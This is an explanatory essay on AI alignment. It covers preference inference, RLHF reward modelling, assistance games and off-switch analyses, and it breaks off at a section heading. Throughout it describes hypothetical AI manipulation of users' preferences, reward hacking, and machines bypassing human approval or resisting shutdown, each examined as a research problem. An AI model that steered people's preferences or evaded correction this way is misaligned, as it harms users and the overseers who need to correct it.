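# Whether AI Systems Can Understand Human Needs or Will Manipulate People Instead

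## Needs, wants and machines that optimise

AI systems now advise people, tutor them, choose what they read and keep them company. To do this well, a system needs some model of what a person wants or needs, and its developers need some measure of whether it has helped. Researchers in the field of AI alignment try to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and interests. They study how a machine could learn what people want, as well as the less obvious problem that a machine aiming to satisfy people may do so by changing them.

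*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her become healthier and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. However, the assistant's training rewards it for her future satisfaction, which it can increase either by continuing to encourage her to eat well or by soothing her worries about her health until she no longer minds eating badly. In the example, soothing scores higher, so the assistant soothes her. Alice ends up eating fast food without guilt and is truly satisfied, though this outcome might well have horrified her when she made her original request.

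The assistant may have understood perfectly what Alice needed. The example leaves open whether AI systems can work out what people need, and whether a system that can do so will serve the need or use its knowledge to get a good score more easily.

### What Alice wants and what she needs

The differences between several everyday words matter in this case. A want is a desire for something. A preference is a ranking of options, which a person shows by choosing or states in words. A need is something whose lack harms a person, whether or not she wants it, so the soothed Alice still needs a decent diet. Interests are wider than needs, since a pay rise, for example, can be in Alice's interest even if she would come to no harm without it. Welfare is how well her life goes overall, and philosophers disagree about what it consists of. Utilitarians have usually taken it to be either happiness or the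 satisfaction of desires. The soothed Alice may be doing well if welfare is happiness, but if it is the satisfaction of desires, the answer depends on whether one counts the desires she began with or the ones she ended up with.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* presents David Wiggins's influential account of what makes some needs special alongside rival accounts. An arsonist needs a match only to start a fire, and nobody has a reason to provide one. Wiggins called needs of this kind instrumental. A categorical need is for something a person must have to avoid harm, and that purpose is part of what "need" means in this sense. The needs that matter most morally, which Wiggins called vital, are those where going without does serious harm, the need is hard to change, and almost nothing else could replace the thing needed.

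Brian Barry denied that needs deserve this standing. He argued that every claim of need is short for "needs X in order to Y", so only the end Y matters. Colton (2023), in *To Have a Need*, accepts that needs carry special weight but finds Wiggins's analysis inadequate. Colton instead explains needs in terms of how the quality of a person's life depends on having the thing needed. The dispute makes little difference in Alice's case. Barry could say that only her health counts, but the assistant has still neglected it.

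Len Doyal and Ian Gough offered a more concrete list, with two basic needs at the top, physical health and autonomy, by which they meant the mental competence to deliberate and choose. Intermediate needs, such as nutritious food, housing, economic security and close relationships, come below these. Soothing Alice damages her physical health, and it may also damage her autonomy if it leaves her less able to think about her own condition. Writers on need also separate needs from their satisfiers, the particular things that meet them. Everyone may need recreation, but one person gets it from music and another only from walking in the mountains. A machine can therefore identify a need correctly and still be wrong about what would meet it.

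Psychologists have studied needs through experiments and surveys. Self-determination theory, a theory of motivation developed by Richard Ryan and Edward Deci, names three basic psychological needs: autonomy, competence and relatedness (connection with other people). *The “What” and “Why” of Goal Pursuits* (Deci and Ryan, 2000) defines needs as necessary conditions for psychological growth, integrity and well-being, a definition close to the philosophers' idea of harm. *Self-Determination Theory* (Ryan and Deci, 2022) adds that the three needs are universal and that thwarting any of them has discernible bad effects. Many people badly want wealth, fame and an attractive appearance, but according to the theory these satisfy the basic needs less directly than close relationships or personal growth do.

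Ryan and Deci use "autonomy" differently from Doyal and Gough, to mean acting with a sense of volition and endorsement. They distinguish this from independence, since a person can willingly depend on a partner. Relying on an AI system therefore does not by itself frustrate the need for autonomy. Alice gave up some independence when she asked her assistant to refuse her future requests, but she did so by choice.

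A large experiment found that people can come to want AI companionship more while the matching need apparently goes unmet. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of a language model that ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. Participants talked with their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. At the first session, they rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the relationship-avoiding ones, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Attachment grew over the same period. Participants became sadder at the end of conversations, and their sadness rose faster with the relationship-seeking versions, which also made them more inclined to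 seek AI companionship in future. Yet the month of use brought no discernible benefit to psychosocial health. The study cannot show what years of use would do, and the absence of a benefit is weaker evidence than a measured harm. Still, a developer who measured only people's wish to come back would have judged the warmer versions a success.

James Griffin's example of a group of scholars shows a problem with having machines serve needs and overrule wants. The scholars must choose between a library extension and exercise equipment. The equipment meets a need, health, while the library satisfies only an informed desire, but they want the library. Griffin thought it odd to say that anyone is obliged to give them the equipment instead. Defenders of need reply that the people concerned can help decide what their needs are and how to meet them. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), who include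 staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, make a similar distinction for AI in *Positive Alignment*. They want systems to support human flourishing, but they distinguish guidance that a user has authorised from goals that someone else defines or enforces on the user's behalf. By that standard, an assistant that refuses Alice's fast-food order has at least some authority to do so, because she asked it to. It is harder to say whether her later self can withdraw that authority.

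### What it means for a machine to optimise

Optimising means searching for whatever makes some number as large as possible. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI where much of the vocabulary comes from, that number is a reward, and the rule that scores outcomes is called the reward function. A policy is the system's rule for choosing an action in each situation. Training usually starts with a policy that acts more or less at random and adjusts it by trial and error to increase the expected total of future rewards.

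Developers can rarely write down a rule that captures what they want, so they use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. *Computational Frameworks for Human Care* (Christian, 2025) collects cases where pursuing the proxy did not achieve the intended goal. In the 1990s David Andre and Astro Teller built a system to play soccer and gave it a fraction of the reward for a goal each time it took possession of the ball. It learned to stand next to the ball and vibrate its paddle, "taking possession" many times a second. In 2016 Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, trained a system on a boat-racing game and rewarded it for in-game points. It left the course and drove in circles around a harbour where bonus items kept reappearing. People do this too. An economist who paid his daughter a dollar each time she helped her little brother use the toilet found her force-feeding him water.

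For a conversation there is no obvious score to write down at all, but people can often recognise a good answer when they see one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes use of this. OpenAI and DeepMind showed the idea in 2017 by teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip. A person watched pairs of short clips and picked the one that looked closer to a backflip, and a few hundred choices, about an hour's work, were enough. For a language model the procedure runs roughly as follows:

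1. Developers start with a model that has learned to continue text, and train it to imitate example answers that people have written.
2. The model produces several answers to the same request, and human raters mark which they prefer.
3. The developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these judgements. It takes a request and an answer and returns a single number.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the first model so that its answers earn higher numbers, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point.

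The reward in step 4 is a prediction of approval. Approval is a preference that someone expressed at one moment, often a hired rater and not the eventual user, and it is two steps removed from a need. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) points out that the raters for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained in this way, had to consider whether answers were helpful, honest and harmless, but the training combined their feedback into one signal. In such a signal, a deep moral commitment counts in the same way as a passing taste for bullet points. Christian observes that caring for someone often requires refusing what they ask for, but a rater judging on the spot is likely to mark down that kind of refusal.

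Some researchers conclude that preferences are the wrong target for AI. *Position* (2026) argues that even coherent and widely shared preferences often lead societies into dysfunction, and that AI should be guided instead by what people aspire to on reflection, such as accuracy over flattery. This reasonably describes what the early Alice wanted from her assistant. But the proposal still leaves a measurement problem, because somebody has to find out what each person would endorse on reflection.

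### The person as a variable

The assistant can change Alice's opinions about her diet, whereas a boat in a game has no opinion about whether circling the harbour counts as winning.

Carroll and colleagues express this by adding one quantity to the standard model, which has a single reward function, R, that stays fixed while the system acts. They replace R with a family of reward functions, R<sub>θ</sub>, where θ is the person's cognitive state: her beliefs, emotions, preferences and anything else that affects how she judges what happens. The system's action influences the next θ just as it influences the rest of the world. The same dinner can therefore get a low score in Alice's current cognitive state and a high score in her next one.

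Suppose, with invented numbers, that Alice rates each evening out of ten. While she is worried about her health, she gives a healthy dinner 6 and a burger 3. Once soothed, she gives the burger 9. Ten healthy dinners score 60 points. If the assistant soothes her over a burger on the first evening and serves burgers from then on, it scores 3 and then nine 9s, or 84. The worried Alice would give those same ten evenings only 30, and the arithmetic doesn't show whether 84 or 30 is the right total.

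A person is a variable in an optimisation problem when her beliefs, moods and preferences appear in it as quantities that the system's actions can change, and changing them can raise the score. Modelling a person is not sinister in itself. A doctor also keeps track of a patient's mood. Nor does anyone object when a thermostat adjusts the temperature of a room, because the temperature does not determine how warm the room ought to be. But Alice's preferences help determine what counts as success for her assistant. When the assistant changes them to raise its score, it is changing the standard by which it should be judged.

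Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) draw the structure as a causal diagram in *Agent Incentives*. A recommendation system chooses posts, the posts affect a user's opinions, and the opinions affect how often the user clicks. If the objective is clicks, a causal path runs from the system's decision through the user's opinions to its reward. The system can then have an incentive to control those opinions, but whether it does in a given case depends on how strong the effects are. The designers wanted posts that suited the user's interests, but polarising posts that make the user's clicks more predictable also satisfy the objective.

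One possible fix is to reward the system for giving people good preferences. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, think it is hopeless to try to write down which preferences are desirable. They call preferences and political beliefs "delicate" parts of the world because it is hard to specify a reward for them and deliberately acting on them can easily do harm. They propose leaving the system with no incentive to use them as a means to its reward.

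The worry is older than machine learning. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), presented the first edition of *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) as a protest against the "inhuman use of human beings". He warned that an organisation can use people "as cogs and levers and rods" instead of as responsible human beings, and that it then matters little that the parts are flesh and blood.

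The revised edition of 1954 quotes a review of Wiener's earlier work by a Dominican friar, Père Dubarle, who imagined a governing machine that would combine measurements of society with the average psychology of human beings to work out the most favourable decisions. Dubarle saw that people would be hard to predict, because they react to the results of the game of governing and its rules keep changing. He thought the predictions could be stable only if the mass of people stayed ignorant enough for a skilled player to exploit them, or had enough goodwill to hand over their decisions to a few. A predictor can therefore do better by making people more predictable, which is close to what Everitt and colleagues fear from a system that maximises clicks.

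Wiener feared that people might use the machine, or equally mechanical political techniques, to control everyone else. He thought the machine itself was far too crude to take control. That part of his warning concerns rulers and institutions more than the objective of a trained system. He came closer to the modern problem when he observed that his contemporaries had plenty of "know-how" but very little "know-what", the ability to decide what their purposes should be. He added that a machine that learns need not make the decisions its owners would have made.

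### Two ways to fail

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes two difficulties. An AI system cannot directly observe a person's true well-being, so it has to estimate it from behaviour, feedback and language, and may model the person wrongly. The system's actions can also shape the person's later preferences and beliefs, which gives it an opportunity to steer the person.

An AI system can misunderstand a person without manipulating her, and vice versa. Suppose the assistant sees Alice order fast food three nights running and concludes that fast food is good for her. If it fills every order and never tries to change her mind, it has misread her but not manipulated her. Now suppose it accurately understands her illness, her fears and the sort of reassurance she finds convincing, and uses that understanding to talk her out of worrying. In this case, it can manipulate her because it understands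 her well. Not all influence is manipulation, since encouraging Alice to cook also changes her, and she asked for it. People disagree about where acceptable influence becomes manipulation. The disagreement is about how and why the system changes her, so a correct model of her does not settle it.

Misreading people and steering them also call for different remedies. Better data and more capable models should reduce misreading, but they also help a system predict what would influence a particular person. Farquhar and colleagues propose removing the incentive to steer people, but acknowledge that a system without it may still change them as a side effect. Removing the incentive also does nothing to correct a system's mistaken view of what someone needs.

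The two failures can also reinforce each other. If the assistant wrongly assumes that Alice would be better off not worrying, and soothes her, her ratings will go up. Developers who check its model of her against those ratings will wrongly conclude that the model is accurate.

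## How a machine infers what a person wants

An assistant meant to help Alice needs evidence about what she wants, and the most plentiful evidence is her behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring goals from behaviour. IRL searches for a reward function that would explain what someone did, rather than a policy that scores well on a given reward function.

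### From choices to a reward function

The learner first records what a person chose and what the alternatives were. It then assumes a model of how people choose, and searches for the reward function that makes the recorded choices most likely under that model.

A machine can infer rewards from people's choices only if someone first specifies how the two are connected. Early methods assumed that people choose perfectly. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) note in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour under that assumption, so researchers had to add a rule for picking one. For example, a reward function that gives every outcome zero fits any behaviour, since no choice is then a mistake. The assumption also implies that people vary their choices only when they are indifferent between the options, but real people's choices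 vary a good deal.

Much of the field therefore assumes noisy rationality, also known as Boltzmann rationality:

P(a) ∝ exp(β R(a))

Here P(a) is the probability that the person chooses option a, and R(a) is the reward of that option. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and the learner divides by the total over all options so that the probabilities add up to one. The number β measures how reliably the person picks better options. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and when β is large the person almost always chooses the best option.

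Suppose Ben lies in bed with his phone on 100 nights. On 80 of them he scrolls through a feed, and on 20 he goes to sleep. Dividing one probability by the other gives

P(scroll) / P(sleep) = exp(β [R(scroll) − R(sleep)]) = 80/20 = 4

With β = 1, the inferred advantage of scrolling is ln 4, or about 1.39.

On this first reading, Ben gets 1.39 more units of reward from scrolling than from sleeping. The data determine only the product of β and this difference, so the difference would be 0.69 if β were 2 and 2.77 if β were 0.5. The data also don't determine the overall level of reward. Rewards of 101.39 and 100 fit exactly as well as 1.39 and 0, so the learner cannot infer whether Ben enjoys either activity. The sample of 100 nights is also fairly small. If the nights are independent, a 95% interval around 1.39 runs from about 0.9 to 1.9.

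The model treats Ben's 20 nights of sleep as errors, so a system that maximised this reward function would have him scroll on all 100 nights. The model cannot treat his 80 nights of scrolling as the errors, although habit, for example, could produce the same counts even if he wanted to sleep.

*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) derives the exponential form from axioms, one of which is the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that adding an option not change the relative odds of the others. This is reasonable when the options are unrelated, but often they are not. If Ben installs a second feed that he likes exactly as much as the first, the rule keeps the odds at 4 to 1 for each feed against sleep, and his predicted nights of sleep fall from 20 to 11. In practice, the second feed would probably take most of its nights from the first.

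The same rule can apply to many other signals. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats various kinds of human feedback as noisily rational choices from a set of options. Sometimes the options are explicit, as when a rater compares two answers. Otherwise the learner has to guess what the person could have done instead, and a wrong guess can distort the result. If Ben was on call for 30 of his scrolling nights and could not have slept, only the other 50 were real choices, and the inferred advantage drops to 0.92.

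Ben may still be learning what he likes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) models such a person by using their current estimate of the reward in the exponential rule, and assumes that this estimate approaches the true reward over time. Under that assumption, his later choices are better evidence of what he likes than his early ones.

### From comparisons to a reward model

RLHF relies on a close relative of this rule. When developers turn raters' comparisons into a reward model, they commonly use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the probability that a rater prefers A is

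P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

This is noisy rationality with two options and β set to 1. If 80 out of 100 raters prefer A, the best-fitting gap between the scores is again 1.39.

During training, the reward model, usually a neural network, receives a penalty for each comparison equal to −ln of the probability it gave to the rater's choice. If it scores both answers equally, it gives each choice a probability of 50%, and the penalty is always 0.69. If it scores A 1.39 higher than B, the penalty is 0.22 for each of the 80 raters who chose A and 1.61 for each of the 20 who chose B, for an average of 0.50. Any other difference in scores gives a higher average. Because the network learns from many comparisons, it can also score answers that nobody has compared.

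The raters could have split for different reasons and still produced the gap of 1.39. All 100 might have found A slightly better and chosen a little inconsistently, or 20 of them might have had a strong, settled objection to A. The formula gives the same score in both cases, and reinforcement learning then pushes the language model towards A.

### A game with a hidden goal

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues see two flaws in having a robot watch people, infer their reward function and act on it. The first is that the robot could take on the person's desires as its own. A robot that watches someone reach for coffee every morning should learn to bring coffee, not to want coffee itself. This is easy to fix by making the robot's objective the person's reward, whatever that turns out to be. The second flaw, which is harder to fix, is the assumption that people behave as though the robot were not there.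 Someone who wants a robot to learn to make coffee will explain the steps and point out where the spare supplies are, which helps the robot learn even though it takes longer than just making the coffee.

They therefore describe the problem as a two-player game, now usually called an assistance game. The human and the robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that encodes what the human wants. Only the human knows θ. The robot starts with a prior, a probability for each possible value of θ, and updates it as it watches the human act. θ stays fixed throughout this game, whereas in Carroll and colleagues' model of Alice it is her cognitive state, which can change.

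Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the game with office supplies. A person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.52, so the person slightly prefers paperclips. If she were working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. Suppose the robot starts with all values of θ equally likely and assumes she is choosing the best items as if she were working alone. From two paperclips, it would infer only that θ is above 0.5. Its average estimate would be 0.75, so it would make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, the robot infers that she is indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.04 on her own work but gains 3.2 on the robot's, so the shared reward gives her a reason to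 teach the robot even though the rules don't require it.

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, builds a general case for safer AI on this idea. A machine that is trying to serve a person but is unsure how has a reason to watch them, ask before acting and accept correction, whereas one that treats its objective as known has nothing to learn from their objections. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) gives a domestic example. A person says they want a quick Italian dinner and boils some water, so the robot fetches pasta. Several pasta dishes are still possible, so it asks whether they want red or white sauce. The method asks a question only when the expected information is worth the interruption, and it made significantly fewer mistakes than the methods it was tested against.

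### The off-switch game

A machine with almost any fixed goal has some reason to stop people from switching it off, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when this reason disappears. In the game, a robot is considering an action whose value to a human it does not know. It can act at once, bypassing the human; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or defer, which means announcing the action and letting the human either allow it or switch the robot off.

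Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. A human who never errs will allow the action when it is good and press the off switch when it is bad. The robot therefore does best by leaving the switch alone and deferring to the human, which is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average.

If the human makes the wrong decision at a rate e, good actions go ahead with probability 1 − e and bad ones with probability e, so deferring is worth 6(1 − e) − 4e, or 6 − 10e. This equals the value of acting at once when e is 0.4, which is also the robot's chance of being wrong about the action. The two rates match because the possible gain and loss are the same size. In that case, deferring is better only if the human errs less often than the robot would by acting at once.

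| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to an error-free human | Human error rate at which deferring stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses by deferring to a human who always decides correctly, and that it gains whenever the action might be either good or bad. This result depends on the link between the human's decision and the action's value. If the switch went off at random, deferring would never beat the better of the robot's other two options, acting immediately or switching itself off.

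They also give a formula for humans who make mistakes. Suppose the robot's estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The advantage of deferring over the robot's best alternative is then

Δ = σ² × S − |μ| × C

S is the average rate at which the human's probability of allowing the action rises with its value, and C is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The robot therefore has more reason to defer when it is more uncertain, and less when it has a strong opinion and the human is erratic. Sometimes a designer would want the robot not to defer. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to offer the child an off switch.

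Designers cannot solve the problem by making robots as unsure as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want would not know which action to propose. In the paper's simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to defer but made it less useful.

### How long deference lasts

As a robot learns, it moves down the table and tolerates less and less human error, approaching none. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute bases an objection on this, known as the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents it along with an exchange between him and Russell. The objection is that once a machine has learned all it usefully can about people, it will act on its best estimate and no longer have a reason to defer. A machine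 that foresees this also has a reason to resist being switched off now, so that it can finish learning and then act.

This would be harmless if the final estimate were right. But if a flaw in the learning rule has left the machine certain that people want the universe filled with paperclips in their favourite colour, asking them questions will only teach it which colour they prefer.

Russell replies that the example depends on a badly chosen prior, which gives zero probability to everything people actually want. A machine with a broad prior would gradually learn what people want and behave cautiously in the meantime. He adds that a machine with a very slightly wrong goal could still leave people much better off than their own efforts would. He also responds to the concern that a machine might resist being switched off so that it can keep observing. Observing is also an action, he points out,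 so the machine should propose it and wait, as it would with any other action, unless it is already certain that people would allow it.

Yudkowsky answers that a machine stops exploring when gathering more evidence is no longer worthwhile, which can happen long before it is certain. He also expects any learning rule that people can currently state to settle on values far from human ones. They disagree mainly about whether a machine could end up with a wrong model of people that no evidence would correct. Carey (2017) shows in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that this is at least possible, by constructing cases in which a programmer's error in the set of candidate reward functions removes the machine's incentive to obey a shutdown command. The cases do not show how often real designs would contain such errors.

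A machine can also stop deferring without any such flaw. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adapts Russell's example of an assistant that might book an expensive hotel. In the original version, the booking's value to the traveller is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking outright is worth 10 on average, and asking first is worth 18. Neth changes the range to −10 to 90, so that the assistant is 90% sure the traveller will like the hotel. Booking is now worth 40 and asking 40.5. If the traveller's answer is misleading more than about 1.2% of the time, the assistant does better by not asking. This threshold is far below the 10% in the table because a mistaken "no" loses a booking worth 45 on average, while a mistaken "yes" loses only 5.

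People garble their answers, deceive themselves and change their minds, so a 1.2% allowance for error is small. Neth also argues that making machines uncertain replaces one problem with another that is presumably just as hard. Nobody can write down the right reward function, which was the reason for making machines uncertain, but their deference now depends on giving them the right prior over reward functions.

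An AI system may have reason to bypass human approval even when the human never makes a mistake. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), whose co-authors include Russell, show this with a file-deletion example in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. The human knows whether her computer runs the old or the new operating system, and the assistant knows whether its code was written for the old one or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely. Old code is worth +3 on the old system and −1 on the new one, where it fails harmlessly. New code is worth +5 on the new system and −5 on the old one, which it crashes. If the assistant always waits for approval, they can average at most 1. If it runs old code without asking and waits only with new code, they average 1.75. The assistant bypasses the human because it knows something she doesn't, and powerful AI systems may often be in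 that position.

Russell's group had partly anticipated such cases. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) accepts that a robot can serve an error-prone person better by sometimes disobeying. But it also finds that a wrong model of the person can easily spoil both the robot's obedience and its usefulness, and concludes that designers should err on the side of obedience, for example by giving the robot a richer model of what people might care about. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) supports the emphasis on uncertainty. It proves that a robot dealing with an imperfectly rational human will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain, though uncertainty does not guarantee deference.

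Russell's argument therefore works best while a machine knows little and people judge its actions better than it can. It protects much less against a confident machine with a mistaken model, which is when an off switch matters most. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) adds that the original result assumes an AI that already tries to serve the human's interests, and that building one is an open problem.

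### Assistance games in practice

For years researchers could solve only tiny assistance games, because the robot has to plan over everything it might come to believe about the human. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) cut the computation by an exponential factor in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, but the games in the literature still had fewer than 20 possible goals.

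In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a game based on Minecraft in which an assistant helps a person build a house without seeing the plan. There are more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible plans. The pair gains a point for each correct block placed or removed and loses one for each wrong one. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to build almost nothing because its early guesses were mostly wrong. The paper's own algorithm, also called AssistanceZero, separates prediction from choosing moves. One part of its neural network predicts the plan and another predicts what the person will do next. A search procedure adapted from the game-playing program AlphaZero then uses both predictions to choose a move.

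They needed a simulated person to train it, and their comparison of candidates is a useful test of noisy rationality. A simulated player that approximated the noisy-rationality rule predicted real players' moves much worse than one that imitated recordings of them, with an error score of 12.2 against 1.9. It also built too fast, finishing 96% of a house in five minutes, while real people finished 42%. The simulated players that worked best combined imitation with planning towards the goal.

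With one of these as its partner, the assistant built 26% of the house and cut the partner's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained only to imitate a human expert, as in the first stage of RLHF, built about 3%. Real participants rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the imitation-trained assistant 1.7, and a human expert 4.0. They were impressed that after a player corrected AssistanceZero by removing one or two misplaced blocks, it would remove others like them. Laidlaw and colleagues did not test a full RLHF system, partly because it is hard for a rater to judge a single move in isolation.

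These are good results for inferring a hidden goal, but each house had an exact plan, which the training program could use to score every block, and nobody has such a plan for a person's life. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest extending the method to language models by having one model play a user with a hidden task and another judge whether the assistant completed it. An assistant that fooled the simulated user would still get a low score from the judge. However, the judge would work from a written description of the task, which is still a proxy for what a real user needs.

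*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, July 2026) shows that plain inverse reinforcement learning can leave a person unable to correct a robot. In its example, a person and a robot are building one of two shapes, and each has one block left to place. The square-sided shape needs both blocks at the side, while the taller one needs one at the side and one on top. The person wants the square-sided shape, but the robot gives it a probability of only 20%. She places her block at the side. Someone building the taller shape would make that move half the time, so the robot raises its estimate only to 33%, puts its own block on top and completes the wrong shape. Placing her block on top would not have helped either, because it would have ruled out the square-sided shape.

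They solve this by having the robot assume that people choose their moves partly to inform it. A block at the side then clearly signals the first shape, and the robot identifies that shape correctly whatever it believed beforehand. They prove that this works when every goal has its own signal and signalling has no downside for the human, but they tested it only on the block-building example.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, again including Russell, 2026) studies a human and an assistant who play many rounds. It gives the first efficient learning methods with a guarantee. Over time, the pair's average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. No efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. The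 guarantee requires the human to follow a prescribed learning method too, and it allows the person's preferences to change between rounds only in a sequence settled before play begins. When preferences can depend on earlier rounds, the paper proves fundamental limits on what any assistant can learn. Those limits apply to Alice's assistant, because what it does one evening affects what she wants the next.

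## Why behaviour does not reveal what a person needs

Under noisy rationality, Ben's 80 nights of scrolling and 20 of sleep mean that he gets 1.39 more units of reward from scrolling. But suppose that sleep is actually worth 1 unit more to him, and that a phone within reach exerts a momentary pull of 2.39 units. The pull affects what he does without making the scrolling any better for him. The odds are then

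P(scroll) / P(sleep) = exp(2.39 − 1) = exp(1.39) = 4

The odds are 4 to 1, as before. Both explanations give every possible sequence of nights the same probability, so watching Ben for another 10,000 nights would not help to tell them apart. Infinitely many other explanations also fit the data. If sleep is better for Ben by any amount s, a pull of s + 1.39 gives the same odds.

The two explanations call for different help. If Ben prefers scrolling to sleep, a helpful assistant finds him better videos. If he values sleep more but struggles to stop scrolling, it suggests charging his phone in the kitchen. If the assistant wrongly assumes that he prefers scrolling, the better videos may make it even harder for him to stop, and his extra scrolling would then seem to confirm the assumption.

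### Goals and planners

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this problem arises for any behaviour. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour and includes the person's skill and biases. A pair (p, R) fits the behaviour π if p(R) = π. They assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation cannot help.

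Even then, an observer can mechanically construct at least three pairs that fit:

- **Fully rational:** R gives 1 to whatever the person does in each situation and 0 to everything else, and the planner picks the action with the highest reward.
- **Fully anti-rational:** R gives −1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, and the planner picks the action with the lowest reward.
- **Indifferent:** R is zero everywhere, and the planner ignores it and produces the behaviour like a reflex.

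More generally, reversing the signs of both the goal and the planner in any sensible pair gives a new pair that fits the person's behaviour just as well. The new pair describes a person who wants the opposite and always fails to get it. A machine therefore has no safe policy, because whatever it does, some reward function that fits the evidence makes its shortfall at least half as large as the worst possible one.

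When several explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. The three mechanical pairs need programs only slightly longer than that minimum. A realistic pair needs a much longer one, because it must specify how strong each human bias is and when it operates. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently stronger for chocolate than for wine. Preferring simplicity therefore favours the mechanical pairs. It also doesn't distinguish a realistic pair from its reversed twin, since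 reversing the signs adds almost nothing to the program.

Part of this argument is a conjecture. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that realistic pairs are complex without proving it. They point out, for instance, that cultures differ over what counts as irrational, and that a person may change their mind about it. But the competing pairs certainly exist.

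People still judge each other's wishes and lapses, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as reasonable behaviour. They argue that people could not have learned these assumptions from observation alone. One might be that people who say at breakfast that they regret something usually mean it. If Ben complains every morning about the night before, this assumption favours the explanation that he values sleep. Without it, his complaints are only more behaviour to explain, and could also come from an anti-rational Ben, who acts against his own goals and so complains about the nights he enjoyed.

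Evidence about how a person reaches a decision can also help. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet with a very strong hand. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to seduce him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confident manner that his hand is even better. In this hand the two goals are opposites, but both lead her to call. Someone who could see whether she relied on the cards or on Bob's manner could tell which goal she had, but only if they already knew what each part of her thinking represented.

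*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and mental effort, which covers more cases. Psychologists call this resource rationality. It can explain many apparent biases without a separate rule for each. Habits, for example, save people the effort of planning. The assumption also gives more weight to decisions that people make after longer thought, so a plan Ben makes in the afternoon would count for more than what he does half asleep. This rules out the anti-rational pair, but it is still an assumption about what makes a decision count, and the paper defends it partly on normative grounds.

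Economists who estimate preferences from choices face a similar problem. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that choices alone can't separate what people want from what they believe will happen and how much they care about the future. Researchers can sometimes use outside knowledge to settle one of these. A tennis server presumably wants to win the game, so their choices can reveal which serves they believe work, but no assumption about what Ben wants from his evenings is as safe.

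### When the model of human error is slightly wrong

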